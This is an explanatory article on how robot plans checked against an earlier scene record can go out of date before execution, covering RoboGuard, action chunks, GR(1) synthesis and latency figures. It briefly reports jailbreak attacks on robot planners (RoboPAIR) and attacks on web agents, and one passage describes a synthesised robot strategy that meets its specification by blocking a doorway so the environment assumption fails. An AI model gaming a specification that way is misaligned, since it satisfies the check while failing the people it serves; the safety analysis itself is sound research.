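# Scene changes between plan verification and execution in robot control

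## How is a robot's plan checked, and how can the check go out of date?

A robot that takes orders in everyday language usually turns each order into a plan, which is a sequence of actions such as going somewhere, grasping an object and putting it down. Plan verification means checking that sequence against safety rules before the robot carries it out. The check relies on a description of the surroundings that the robot built earlier from its sensors. If a person walks in or an object moves afterwards, the robot can carry out an approved plan in a scene that the plan was not checked against. Computer security specialists have dealt with the same fault in ordinary software for decades and call it a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw.

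The fault matters more now that general-purpose language models can do the planning. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Agentic Robots* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no training on the particular tasks, averaged a 22% success rate across 42 simulated manipulation tasks, against 19% for the best purpose-trained robot policy they list. Such models can take many seconds to make one decision, and the scene in a kitchen can change in that time.

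### From an order to a movement

The running example is a home robot, an arm on a wheeled base, told to carry a hot pan from the stove to the table. Its cameras show an empty kitchen, the plan passes its check, and the robot sets off.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper by the group Grid Robotics, divides the stages between an order and the robot's first movement into three layers. In the top layer, a language model interprets the order and picks the next action, with the help of software that feeds it information and carries out its decisions. The middle layer consists of skills, which are modules that find an object in an image, plan a path or close the gripper around a handle. In the bottom layer, a motion controller keeps the wheels and joints on course. The motion controller updates its commands roughly 50 to 1,000 times a second and the control skills 5 to 200 times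 a second, while a large model in the top layer may take from several seconds to tens of seconds per decision.

For the pan, the language model might write five steps:

1. `goto(stove)`
2. `switch_off(burner)`
3. `grasp(pan)`
4. `goto(table)`
5. `place(pan, trivet)`

Each step calls a function that engineers wrote beforehand, and the words in brackets are only names. The robot looks up which physical thing a name stands for in its scene record, the stored description of objects, people and places that papers often call a world model. A common form is the scene graph, in which objects and places are nodes and their relations are links. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) uses a scene graph whose nodes are either regions, which are points the robot can drive to, or objects, which include people. A link between two regions marks a drivable path,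 and a link between an object and a region means the robot can reach the object from there. The pan robot's graph would have a stove region and a table region with a path between them, the pan and the burner linked to the stove region, the trivet linked to the table region, and no node for a person.

The robot has to build this record from observations, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* warns that an entry can go stale without notice when someone moves an object. The paper therefore recommends storing when and how the robot obtained each entry. In its example of fetching a red cup, the software logs the cup's identity, location and time of observation, and keeps "the cup was grasped", a past event, separate from "the cup is still held", a current state.

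The plan check compares the five steps with the safety rules. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. Two rules for the pan could look like this:

¬`goto(table)` U `off(burner)`

G (`carrying_hot_pan` → ¬`person_nearby`)

The sign ¬ means "not", U means "until" and G means "at every moment". So the first rule forbids the robot from leaving for the table until the burner is off. The second requires that nobody is nearby whenever the robot is carrying the hot pan.

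To test the first rule, the checker converts it into an automaton, a small diagram of states joined by arrows, and runs the plan through it one step at a time. From the starting state, switching off the burner leads to a state where the robot may leave, while going to the table first leads to a dead end. The plan passes if it finishes in an acceptable state, and this one does. RoboGuard, the safety filter of Ravichandran and colleagues, checks plans with this kind of automaton.

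The second rule depends on whether a person is nearby, which no step of the plan establishes. That fact has to come from the snapshot, the scene record as it stood at the check. The snapshot contains no person and none of the five steps brings one in, so a checker that uses only the snapshot treats `person_nearby` as false throughout, and the plan passes. This result is correct for the kitchen in the snapshot, but it holds for the real kitchen only if nothing relevant changes there except through the robot's own actions. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) lists stale perception among the things a plan can rely on and still pass formal verification. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a plan based on an obsolete scene can use the wrong location or geometry even when the robot has interpreted the instruction correctly.

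Suppose the cameras take their pictures at second 0, the model finishes the plan at second 8 and the check passes at second 9. The robot grasps the pan at second 25, starts carrying it across the room at second 30 and puts it down at second 45. Check time is second 0, when the cameras made the observation that the check relies on, so the nine seconds of planning and checking count towards the delay. Use time is when the robot carries out a given action. The interval between them, here called the gap, is 25 seconds for grasping the pan and 45 seconds for putting it down. A single check therefore leaves a separate gap for each action, and later actions have longer gaps.

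### Step lists and action chunks

Some robots never write their steps down. Instead, a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In the usual design, described in *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), one part of the network encodes the images and words, and a second part, the action expert, predicts what the robot should do next. It normally predicts an action chunk, a short run of movements produced in a single pass through the model. The paper uses K for the number of movements in a chunk and H for the number the robot carries out before switching to a newer chunk. In its worked example, K is 10 and H is 5, so the robot makes the first five movements and discards the other five in favour of the next prediction. Another example in the paper assumes 50 milliseconds per movement, at which pace five movements last a quarter of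 a second. Predicting several movements together keeps the motion consistent, and discarding the later ones lets the robot react sooner to new images.

A chunk also has a small gap between observation and movement, because the VLA computes the whole chunk from one observation. *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) notes that a delay in this computation can leave the robot moving in a physical state that has already changed. But the VLA makes a new observation for every chunk, so it has a chance to follow a pan that someone nudges along the stove. Its output is a series of arm movements with no written steps such as `goto(table)`, so a rule checker cannot apply the burner rule above.

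Many systems combine a language-model planner with a VLA. In the layered arrangement of *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, the language model outputs `grasp(pan)`, and that step may call a VLA. A single model can also do both jobs. π0.5, a VLA that the same paper discusses, first outputs a subtask and then the movements for it. When a pan robot combines planning and control in this way, there is a long gap between the snapshot used to check the plan and the grasp step, and a series of short gaps between observation and movement within the step. The VLA's new observations don't update the plan check, so the gripper closes on a handle seen a fraction of a second ago under a permission that dates from second 0.

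### The file-name race

The classic form of the flaw comes from operating systems, and *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) gives the standard case. Some Unix programs run with the administrator's rights even when an ordinary user starts them. Such a program may need to save data in a file that the user names, but it must write only to files that the user could write to without the program. It therefore makes two calls to the operating system, first `access` to test whether the user may write to the file, and then `open` to open it.

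Say the name is `/tmp/X`. The attacker creates a harmless file with that name and lets the program run the first call, which succeeds. Before the second call, the attacker deletes the file and makes `/tmp/X` an extra name for the system's password file. The program then opens `/tmp/X` with the administrator's rights, which lets the attacker write to the password file, even though both calls worked as their designers intended. Several versions of xterm, a terminal program, had this flaw in their code for logging sessions to a file. The Linux manual's *access(2)* page still warns that using the call this way opens a security hole, and advises programmers to avoid it.

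Bishop and Dilger name two conditions for an exploitable flaw. There must be an interval between an operation and a later one that relies on its result, and someone untrusted must be able to invalidate that result during the interval. If the file is in a directory that the attacker cannot alter, the interval is harmless. For the pan robot, anyone who can enter the kitchen meets the second condition, and most of them won't know that they are invalidating the check.

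Programmers have two good cures, and one is to hold a stable reference to the object itself. The system looks up a path name again each time a program uses it, so the same name can later lead to a different file. A file descriptor, the number that `open` returns, refers to the open file itself. According to the Linux manual's *open(2)* page, this reference is unaffected if someone later removes the path or makes it refer to another file. A program that opens the file first and then inspects it through the descriptor is sure to inspect the file it will write to.

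The other cure is to combine the check and the use into one atomic operation, so that no other process can act between them. Locking the file before the check also prevents such interference. For programmers who can neither use an atomic operation nor avoid sharing the file, MITRE's *CWE-367*, the entry for this flaw in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends shortening the interval between check and use. It adds that this makes an attack harder but will not fix the problem.

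### Why a kitchen allows neither cure in full

A file descriptor is reliable because the operating system keeps the list of open files and every access goes through it. A robot has no such intermediary for a pan, so its reference to "the pan" is an estimate from images that can become wrong as the view changes or the objects move. *FIT-MAC* (2026), a framework that supervises VLAs, allows for this by keeping a confidence value with its lock on the target object. It calls for a correction if the confidence drops below a threshold or the locked object no longer matches the observed scene or the spatial relation in the task.

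A robot's grip is its closest equivalent to a file descriptor, because once the gripper holds the pan, nobody can easily exchange it for another. But a grip can slip, which is why the red-cup software distinguishes "was grasped" from "is still held". A grip also secures only one object, not the trivet, the floor between stove and table, or the people in the house. Bishop and Dilger observe that a file may change in two ways, because its name can come to refer to a different file or the file itself can change, and a descriptor protects only against the first. The held object can likewise change if somebody tips a jug of water into the pan while the robot holds it.

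An indivisible step is even harder to arrange. An operating system can shut out other processes for the short time it takes to test and open a file, but carrying a pan takes many seconds, and a robot cannot make everyone in the household keep still for that long. Software agents already face a milder version of this problem. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that operate web browsers. In *Atomicity for Agents*, they trace the flaw to the lack of an atomic check-and-use for web pages, meaning that no standard mechanism lets an outside program freeze a page while the program decides what to click. A fence with an interlocked gate around a factory robot comes fairly close to a lock because it keeps people out while the robot moves, but a home robot has to work among people.

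Where an agent's actions are all software calls, engineers can come closer to the second remedy. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) combined each check and the call that depends on it into a single operation. In a simulated Slack workspace, this cut the average time between the two calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, because the language model no longer had to process the first result before making the second call. A robot could also save this processing time, but its walk from the stove to the table would take as long as before, and a person could enter at any point during it.

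A third option in software is to let the mistake happen and then undo it. Coding agents, for example, restore an earlier version of the file and try again. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* lists this among the assumptions that fail for robots, since many physical actions are irreversible. MITRE's catalogue suggests checking the resource again after use, which is sensible for files, but a later check can't undo an injury such as a scalded arm.

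### A definition, and the person it misses

Jiang and colleagues give the flaw a formal definition. Let *a* be the action that the agent has chosen, *s_c* the state of the environment at check time and *s_u* its state at use time. Bind(*a*, *s*) stands for the binding of the action in state *s*: the concrete element or value that *a* refers to there. The agent is vulnerable when

*s_c* ≠ *s_u* and Bind(*a*, *s_c*) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s_u*).

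In words, the state changes during the gap, and the same action now applies to a different target. The second condition implies the first, because the binding for a given action depends only on the state.

A swapped pan fits the definition well. If someone replaces the pan on the burner with another while the language model is still planning, the step `grasp(pan)` refers to the first pan when it is checked and to the second when it is used.

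If the pans stay where they are and a person walks in without touching anything, `grasp(pan)` still refers to the same pan, `goto(table)` to the same table and `place(pan, trivet)` to the same trivet. Bind returns the same answer for every step, so the plan is not vulnerable under the formula, even though the robot is about to break the rule about carrying a hot pan near people.

The words "or value" in the formula could cover a change in price. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack in which the price on a shop page goes up after the agent has decided to buy, while the confirm button stays where it was. The click still lands on the right button, but the purchase exceeds the user's spending limit. The formula covers this case if the price counts as part of what the click refers to. The person in the kitchen is harder to include, because no step of the plan refers to people. Bind could be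 broadened to include everything that any safety rule mentions, but it would then no longer describe what an action refers to.

Broader definitions work better here. Lilienthal and Hong describe an action that operates on a different state than the agent assumed. This covers the person, but taken literally it also covers a cat turning over on a chair. MITRE's stricter definition requires that the state of a resource changes between check and use in a way that invalidates the results of the check. If the resource is the whole kitchen, this covers the person but probably not the cat. A robot is exposed to the whole family of check-to-use flaws, including the subclass that Bishop and Dilger called "binding flaws" in 1996, in which a name comes to refer to a different object.

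### Three kinds of change

The broad definition gathers together changes that a robot would have to detect in quite different ways. Three kinds cover the pan example.

In a **changed binding**, a name or coordinate in the plan refers to a different thing than it did when the plan was checked. Suppose someone moves the pan to the sink and puts a similar one, full of hot oil, on the same burner. The robot grasps the second pan, carries it and puts it down, and every step succeeds. Similarly, if the plan gives the trivet's position as coordinates and someone replaces the trivet with a phone, the robot sets the hot pan on the phone. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* advises stating decisions in a form that survives small changes, such as "place the cup on the shelf" instead of a fixed arm position. This would prevent the trivet error but not the pan error, because the word "pan" fits both pans.

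**Newly broken rule.** The targets stay the same, but a safety condition that held at check time no longer holds. At second 32, a child runs in between the stove and the table. The pan is still the right pan, the trivet is still free, and the robot could finish the task as planned. Re-identifying the pan will not reveal the child, so the robot has to look for something that is not in its list of steps.

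A **lost precondition** is a fact that an action depends on but that is no longer true. For example, the last step needs a free trivet, but someone has put a salad bowl on it. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) defines a "situation" as an unexpected state of the world that blocks a plan which would normally succeed, and gives objects displaced by humans as one cause. The paper's planner turns each precondition into a question about what the camera shows and goes through the questions one at a time. When the scene graph is wrong, the planner corrects it and makes a new plan.

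How much a lost precondition matters depends on when it happens. If the pan is gone before the robot reaches the stove, the gripper closes on nothing and dinner is delayed. If the bowl lands on the trivet at second 35, the robot is in the middle of the room holding a hot pan with nowhere to put it. Still, a lost precondition is usually noticed, because the action fails or cannot start. The other two kinds leave every step workable, so the robot may carry hot oil past a child and still report success.

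One event can belong to more than one kind. If the household has a rule against carrying open oil, swapping the pans both changes a binding and breaks the rule. A person who comes in to clear the table may take away the trivet while standing next to the pan.

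## What does a passed check guarantee?

The pan plan passed its check because the snapshot showed an empty kitchen. How much we can conclude from that about the real kitchen depends on what the checker proved. RoboGuard, the safety filter of Ravichandran and colleagues, is a good case to study because their paper, accepted by a journal in February 2026, states the guarantee as a theorem.

### How RoboGuard reaches a verdict

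RoboGuard works in two stages. In the first, a language model translates general rules into constraints for the robot's current surroundings. The designer supplies a few rules in plain English, such as "do not harm others", and a list of the functions that the robot can call. While the robot operates, the model also receives the current scene graph as text. It never receives the user's messages. Those go to a separate language model that writes the plans, so a message that leads the planner to write a harmful plan doesn't reach the model that writes the constraints.

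The shielded model writes out its reasoning about how each rule applies to the scene graph, one rule at a time, and outputs formulas in temporal logic. RoboGuard joins them with "and" into a single formula, φ_safe. The formulas are built from function calls on entries in the graph. In one test scene, the graph showed a person at a spot called `ground_21`. The model wrote G(¬`goto(ground_21)`), with the explanation that the robot might otherwise collide with the person.

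That formula forbids a place because someone was there when the model read the graph, but it doesn't mention the person. If the person walks to a neighbouring spot, the robot must still avoid the empty one and may drive to the occupied one. The handwritten rule about the hot pan mentioned people, whereas in RoboGuard the snapshot also determines which constraints exist.

The second stage runs the automaton check already described, without a language model, to test the plan's sequence of function calls against φ_safe. If the plan passes, RoboGuard leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, RoboGuard discards the plan and returns φ_safe in its place, which allows the robot only behaviour that satisfies the constraints.

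### One plan, two scene records

Suppose the designer's rules are "never leave a hot burner unattended" and "do not harm anyone". For the empty kitchen, the model might write only the familiar burner rule:

φ₁ = ¬`goto(table)` U `switch_off(burner)`

If the scene graph showed a child at the table, the model would add a ban on going there:

φ₂ = φ₁ ∧ G ¬`goto(table)`

Each automaton needs three states: *hot* while the burner is on, *clear* once it is off, and *broken* after a forbidden step, with no way out. The plan must finish in *clear* to pass. The automata differ in only one transition. From *clear*, the step `goto(table)` leads back to *clear* under φ₁ but to *broken* under φ₂.

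| Step | State under φ₁ (nobody in the record) | State under φ₂ (child at the table in the record) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | hot | hot |
| `goto(stove)` | hot | hot |
| `switch_off(burner)` | clear | clear |
| `grasp(pan)` | clear | clear |
| `goto(table)` | clear | broken |
| `place(pan, trivet)` | clear | broken |
| Verdict | accept | reject |

The two runs use the same plan and household rules and differ only in the record. If a child sits down at the table at second 10, one second after the check, the robot still has the verdict in the middle column, but the kitchen now matches the right-hand column.

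### The theorem and its unstated premise

The theorem holds for any plan the planner proposes, even a malicious one. Ravichandran and colleagues write that the second stage "will always provide a safe control plan, as determined by the safety specifications", meaning φ_safe. They add that safety therefore depends on how well φ_safe matches what the designer would consider safe in that context.

The guarantee also depends on time. Let Φ(M) be the constraints that the language model produces from a scene record M, let M₀ be the snapshot, and let Mₜ be a correct record of the scene at a later time t. The theorem establishes that the output satisfies Φ(M₀), but the household needs an action carried out at time t to comply with Φ(Mₜ). The theorem guarantees this only if Φ(M₀) forbids at least as much as Φ(Mₜ) would at every time t when the output is used.

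This premise is a little weaker than "nothing changes". If a person leaves the kitchen, a constraint becomes unnecessary and the robot is merely too cautious, but if a person arrives, a constraint is missing. The premise also covers swapped objects. If someone replaces the pan with one full of hot oil, checking the scene again might produce a ban on `grasp(pan)` that the approved plan never had to satisfy.

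Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for an accurate world model as RoboGuard's first limitation. They write that a severely compromised model would cause safety failures, and that preventing this requires safeguards on perception. But better perception at check time would not have helped the pan robot, because its record was entirely accurate at second 0.

Other ways of checking a plan before execution also depend on the scene, or leave it out. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare two rules about an oven in *SENTINEL*, a framework for testing language-model agents. A checker can confirm from the list of steps that the agent turns the oven off again, but not that the hot oven is clear of kitchen paper, because the steps don't include the paper's location. The researchers therefore also run the plan in a simulator and check the resulting movements. This second check covers positions,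 but only those in the simulated room.

*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses a language model to look for missing, redundant or misplaced steps, such as pouring the same tea twice. The checker receives the task description and the list of steps. A plan that passes may be sensibly ordered, but the check does not show who is in the room.

### What the experiments tested

Ravichandran and colleagues measured how often a user could get a robot to carry out a harmful plan. They chose seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit and driving into a person, wrote ten versions of each request, and tested them in three simulated settings, for 210 trials per attack. The strongest attack prepared without access to RoboGuard was RoboPAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until the planner complies. Under this attack, the robot executed unsafe plans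 in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the attacker could see the scene graph and RoboGuard's constraints and adapt to them, the robot executed unsafe plans in 5.2% of trials. RoboGuard did not block any of the harmless tasks.

Since the automaton stage enforces whatever constraints it gets, the failures came from constraints that were missing or wrong. In some scenes, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When the model output constraints without written reasoning, the success rate of attacks in the office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

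They then repeated the test on a real wheeled robot, using five versions of each request for a total of 35 harmful behaviours. RoboPAIR succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it. This supports the simulation results, but even if the 35 trials were independent, zero failures by RoboGuard would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

All these trials gave the robot malicious instructions. The researchers varied the simulated scenes by adding and removing objects and regions, which tests whether the model can write constraints for an unfamiliar place. They report no trial in which they changed a scene after RoboGuard had approved a plan for it. The 2.3% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often a robot with RoboGuard would carry a hot pan towards a child who entered after the plan was approved.

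### A person who was not on the map

One real-robot run came closer to the pan problem. The user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. At first the scene graph contained no person, so RoboGuard generated no constraints. The planner began with harmless exploration, which RoboGuard allowed. As the robot drove around, its mapping software added a person to the graph, and RoboGuard then generated and enforced a constraint against driving to that person.

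Approval in this system is provisional. The planner revises its plan as the graph grows, and RoboGuard checks each new version against constraints derived from the latest graph. If RoboGuard had only rerun the automaton with the original, empty set of constraints, it would have approved a plan that would cause a collision.

A pan robot could use the same method at second 25, before leaving the stove. If the cameras had detected a child at the table by then, the graph would include the child, the model would write the ban in φ₂, and the robot would stay at the stove.

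The episode does not show how quickly this works. Ravichandran and colleagues report that a check takes one language-model query and roughly 4,300 tokens (the word fragments that such models process), but not how many seconds it takes. They also don't report how long the robot took to react after the person came into view, or how far from the person it was when it reacted. They describe a check on candidate plans, so it is unclear whether a new constraint would interrupt a movement already under way. The child who runs in at second 32 does so during `goto(table)`, several seconds before the next step is due to be checked.

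The robot's `goto` function takes a destination and finds its own route. Taken literally, a formula such as G ¬`goto(region)` rules out that region as a destination but still allows the robot to drive through it on the way to somewhere else. If a child is standing between the stove and the table, a new constraint of this form might not help even if it is added in time.

### Strategies for a scene that moves

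Reactive synthesis, an older line of research, allows for a changing scene. The designer describes what the surroundings may do, and software searches for a strategy that works in every case described. The strategy is a rule for choosing the next action from sensor readings, so it can include a response to a person walking in.

Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, write the task as an implication:

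φₑ ⇒ φₛ

The left side, φₑ, contains the assumptions about the environment, and the right side, φₛ, contains the required behaviour of the robot. Each side covers the starting situation, the changes allowed from one step to the next, and the things that must happen again and again. Formulas of this shape belong to a fragment of temporal logic called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. The restriction makes synthesis faster. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) explains that synthesis from full temporal logic can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, while GR(1) is far more tractable.

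The software treats the problem as a game. In each round the environment moves first, within the limits of φₑ, and then the robot observes the result and moves. If the robot has a strategy that satisfies φₛ whatever the environment does, the task is *realizable*, and the software outputs the strategy as an automaton. If there is no such strategy, the designer finds out before running the robot.

In Kress-Gazit and colleagues' main example, a robot searches four places for Nemo. When it sees him, it stays put and switches its camera on, and if he disappears, it resumes the search. No fixed list of steps could do this, because the right next step depends on what Nemo does.

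### Two rooms and a person

Put the stove in the kitchen and the table in a dining room next door. A person may enter or leave the dining room in any round. The robot starts in the kitchen with the hot pan in its gripper. It can wait, carry the pan into the dining room, carry it back, or put it down once it is there. The safety rule is that whenever the person is in the dining room, the robot must be in the kitchen or have finished:

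G (`person` → `kitchen` ∨ `finished`)

This strategy obeys the rule:

| Where the robot is | Person in the dining room | Dining room empty |
|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen with the pan | wait | carry the pan in |
| In the dining room with the pan | go back to the kitchen | put the pan down |

It needs no assumption about when the person arrives. The five-step plan from the earlier check has no equivalent of the first column, so the robot has no response to a person who arrives after the check.

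The pan should also reach the table eventually, and this is harder to guarantee. If the person sits in the dining room all evening, the robot waits all evening. Without further assumptions the software has to report that the whole task is unrealizable. The designer might therefore add that the dining room is empty again and again:

G F ¬`person`

Here F means "at some point from now on". But this isn't enough either. A person who comes in every second round satisfies the assumption, and yet the robot carries the pan in, retreats, carries it in and retreats for ever. The robot needs two empty rounds in a row, one to enter and one to put the pan down. With X for "in the next round", the assumption becomes:

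G F (¬`person` ∧ X ¬`person`)

Now the task is realizable, since the robot can deliver the pan in the first quiet pair of rounds at the latest.

Two more assumptions are built into the model without being written as formulas. The first is that the person never enters the kitchen, since the model has no symbol for a person there. The second is that the robot can leave before anyone gets near the pan, since it sees the person and retreats within a single round. If backing out takes five seconds and a child crosses the room in two, the strategy is dangerous in the house even though it is correct in the game.

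A robot can also satisfy the specification by making an assumption false. Suppose the model includes the doorway, and the person cannot leave the dining room while the robot stands in the doorway. If the robot stays there, the dining room is never empty. The assumption is then false, so the implication φₑ ⇒ φₛ is true and the strategy counts as a success even though dinner is never served. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) addresses this problem by looking for strategies that leave the environment able to meet its assumptions.

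 looking for strategies that leave the environment able to meet its assumptions.

Conner and colleagues found a related problem in software that generates controllers for real robots, including a quadcopter. Some of their specifications were realizable, but the resulting strategies could enter loops from which the robot could not reach its goal. They recommend inspecting every strategy after synthesis, because realizability alone does not show that a controller is ready for use.

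### When an assumption breaks

An implication is true whenever its left side is false. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore note that if the environment does not satisfy φₑ, there is no guarantee about the robot's behaviour. The robot's behaviour then depends on which assumption has failed.

If the person never leaves the dining table, the assumption about quiet rounds fails, but the robot keeps waiting in the kitchen and still obeys the safety rule. More generally, under the strict version of GR(1) that Conner and colleagues use, the safety guarantees hold as long as the environment respects its starting conditions and step-by-step limits, even if something that should keep happening stops. No software can detect such a failure at any particular moment, because two quiet rounds might still come.

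A broken step-by-step limit is more serious. Suppose the designer adds a sensor for people in the kitchen and assumes that it always reads "nobody". If a child walks in, the automaton has no arrow for the new reading. Kress-Gazit and colleagues expect execution to halt in most such cases, as it would if somebody carried the robot to another room. The robot would then stand still beside the child, holding a hot pan, and stopping there may not be the safest response.

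If the sensors miss the change, the robot continues its strategy because every reading still fits the assumptions. This can happen when the kitchen has no sensor or a child is below the camera's view. Kress-Gazit and colleagues assume perfect sensors and leave imperfect ones to future research.

Later controllers are designed to recover from failures that the robot can detect. Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events*, build recovery moves into the strategy and revise the assumptions when observations contradict them. *INPROVF* (2025) describes other controllers that maintain safety during a temporary violation or tolerate a fixed number of violations in a row.

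Meng and Kress-Gazit timed such a recovery on a real robot in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024). The robot had to move a block out of the way and then move a cup between tables, on the assumption that certain other obstacles would stay put. After the robot started to pick up the block, a stone moved to the spot where the block was meant to go. A runtime monitor, which checks conditions while the robot acts, detected the violation and stopped the movement. The software took 0.4 seconds to relax the assumption, 16 seconds to find a new skill that would put the block elsewhere, and 1.1 seconds to compute a new strategy.

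That is 17.5 seconds in all, longer than the 15 seconds the pan robot needs to carry the pan across the room. The conditions were also favourable, because a motion-capture system tracked the robot and the objects. The relaxed assumption allows only the change just observed, in the situation in which it occurred, so a stone that later moves somewhere else can violate it again.

### Why homes resist a list of assumptions

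Part of the difficulty is the size of the model. In a home with five rooms and four residents, each of whom is in one of the rooms or out, the residents can be distributed in 6⁴ = 1,296 ways. Multiplying by five positions for the robot and by 16 for four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the burner is on, gives 103,680 states. In 2009 Kress-Gazit and colleagues needed about an hour on a desktop computer to produce an automaton with 50,000 states. Newer tools represent many states at once and run on faster machines, so a model of this size is less of an obstacle today.

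The list itself is harder to complete. A factory designer can justify assuming that nobody enters an area by fencing it off. But a home has guests, pets and toddlers, and somebody may put a salad bowl on the trivet or pour water into the pan. The software checks the robot's strategy against every behaviour that φₑ allows, but it cannot determine which behaviours φₑ should have allowed. RoboGuard's language model can write a constraint for an object that no designer listed, but only if the object is already in the scene graph.

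Assuming very little does not solve the designer's problem either. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) describe handling dynamic changes without losing provable guarantees as a central open challenge. They write that strategies that prepare for everything in advance can be very inefficient, and that a strategy that reacts to changes and still provably meets the specification may not exist. Some researchers model people as adversaries to cover the worst case. In the pan robot's home, the worst case is a person who may appear in any room, right next to the robot, at any moment. No strategy can then guarantee both dinner and the safety rule, and the robot can be sure of obeying the rule only by leaving the hot pan on the stove.

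## How long is the gap, and how much safety is lost in it?

The pan robot's gap lasts a fraction of a second within an action chunk, seconds while a language model reasons about the next step, and 45 seconds for putting the pan down. On a longer errand, the approved plan could be minutes old.

The table below converts these ages into distances walked at 1.6 metres per second. ISO 13855, the international standard for placing safeguards around machines, assumes this speed, according to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment manufacturer Pilz. The standard leaves out running, jumping and falling, as BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024) notes, so a running child would get further than the table shows.

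The reasoning times in the table come from *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which timed eight models as they steered a robot through a simulated city. The table uses the shortest and longest averages. The rows for action chunks assume that the VLA needs 100 milliseconds to compute a chunk and that the robot carries out five movements from it, each lasting 50 milliseconds.

| What the robot relies on | Age of the observation | Distance a person walks |
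|---|---|---|
| Action chunk, average movement | 0.2 s | 0.32 m |
| Action chunk, oldest movement | 0.3 s | 0.48 m |
| One reasoning call, fastest model | 4.9 s | 7.8 m |
| One reasoning call, slowest models | 40.4 s | 65 m |
| Approved plan, grasping the pan | 25 s | 40 m |
| Approved plan, putting the pan down | 45 s | 72 m |
| Plan approved five minutes ahead | 300 s | 480 m |

Few kitchens are eight metres long, so anyone in or near one could reach the pan during a single reasoning call, even with the fastest model. The image used for that call then no longer reliably shows who is close by. The image used to generate an action chunk still shows where people are to within about half a metre. That may be accurate enough for driving past somebody, but not for putting down a hot pan beside a hand.

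### Inside an action chunk

How old an image gets depends on when the robot requests a new chunk and what it does while it waits. Wen and colleagues compare three schedules in VLALagBench. They measure the computing delay, L, in control steps, where one step is the time for one movement. With 50-millisecond steps, a 100-millisecond delay gives L = 2. H is again the number of movements the robot carries out from each chunk, here 5.

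In synchronous execution, the robot captures an image, stands still for two steps while the VLA computes, and then makes its five movements. The first begins two steps after the image and the fifth begins six steps after it. The average of these ages is the observation staleness:

(H − 1)/2 + L = (5 − 1)/2 + 2 = 4 steps = 200 ms

In asynchronous execution, the robot keeps moving on the previous chunk while the VLA computes the next one. The "lazy" version requests a new chunk only when L movements of the current one are left. When the new chunk arrives, the time for its first two movements has already passed, so the robot skips them and makes the next five. The image behind these five movements is two steps old at the first and six steps old at the last, the same as when the robot pauses for each computation.

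The "continuous" version starts a new computation as soon as the last one ends. A chunk then arrives every L steps and the robot uses only L movements from it. Putting H = L into the formula gives

(3L − 1)/2 = (3 × 2 − 1)/2 = 2.5 steps = 125 ms

The most important case for safety is a scene change just after the camera captures an image, which the average doesn't show. The last movement based on that image starts L + H − 1 steps after the capture and ends one step later.

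| Schedule | Average age | Age when the oldest movement begins | Age when it ends | Time between requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 200 ms | 300 ms | 350 ms | 350 ms |
| Lazy asynchronous | 200 ms | 300 ms | 350 ms | 250 ms |
| Continuous asynchronous | 125 ms | 150 ms | 200 ms | 100 ms |

Suppose a child reaches towards the pan immediately after the robot takes an image. Under the first two schedules, the robot cannot respond to the hand for the next 350 milliseconds, and at walking speed the child covers 56 centimetres in that time. Continuous execution cuts the delay to 200 milliseconds but needs two and a half times as many computations as lazy execution. Its advantage also shrinks as L grows, and at L = 5 it is identical to lazy execution.

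A delay of 100 milliseconds is realistic. Wen and colleagues cite 72.8 milliseconds for the VLA π0.5 on a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer small enough to fit on the robot. Their simulation rounds this up to 100 because a new chunk can take effect only at the next control step. They estimate 217.9 milliseconds for a much faster processor reached over a slow cloud connection, with nearly all of that time spent on the network.

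### What a tenth of a second costs

To measure the effect of delay, Wen and colleagues put moving targets into LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. They chose four tasks that public VLAs almost always complete when nothing moves, so that they could blame any failures on the delay. The tasks were dropping a packet of cream cheese into a basket, setting a bowl on a plate, picking a bowl up from a cabinet, and pulling open a drawer. The basket, plate or cabinet travelled round a closed loop at a constant speed between 1 millimetre and 20 centimetres per second. The researchers added delays of up to 250 milliseconds and ran each combination 200 times.

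With the plate moving at 10 centimetres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut π0.5's success at setting the bowl down from 71.5% to 40.5%. At the same speed and delay, its success at picking up the moving bowl fell from 86.5% to 74.0%. Both results are for synchronous execution. When the targets moved at 1 millimetre per second, even a 200-millisecond delay changed success by only a few percentage points. Benchmarks with stationary objects don't reveal the problem because the bowl and plate stay in place while the robot pauses to compute, so the robot only finishes later.

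Setting the bowl down is worse affected because it requires more precision. The bowl has to land within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre, and a plate moving at 10 centimetres per second covers 2 centimetres in 200 milliseconds, but the basket has an opening 12.2 centimetres wide.

Stale images are only part of the explanation, since a robot that keeps pausing also falls behind a moving target. Wen and colleagues separate the two effects by treating a delay as if it made the target faster by a factor λ:

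λ = 1 + a (s − s₀)/s₀ + b I/H

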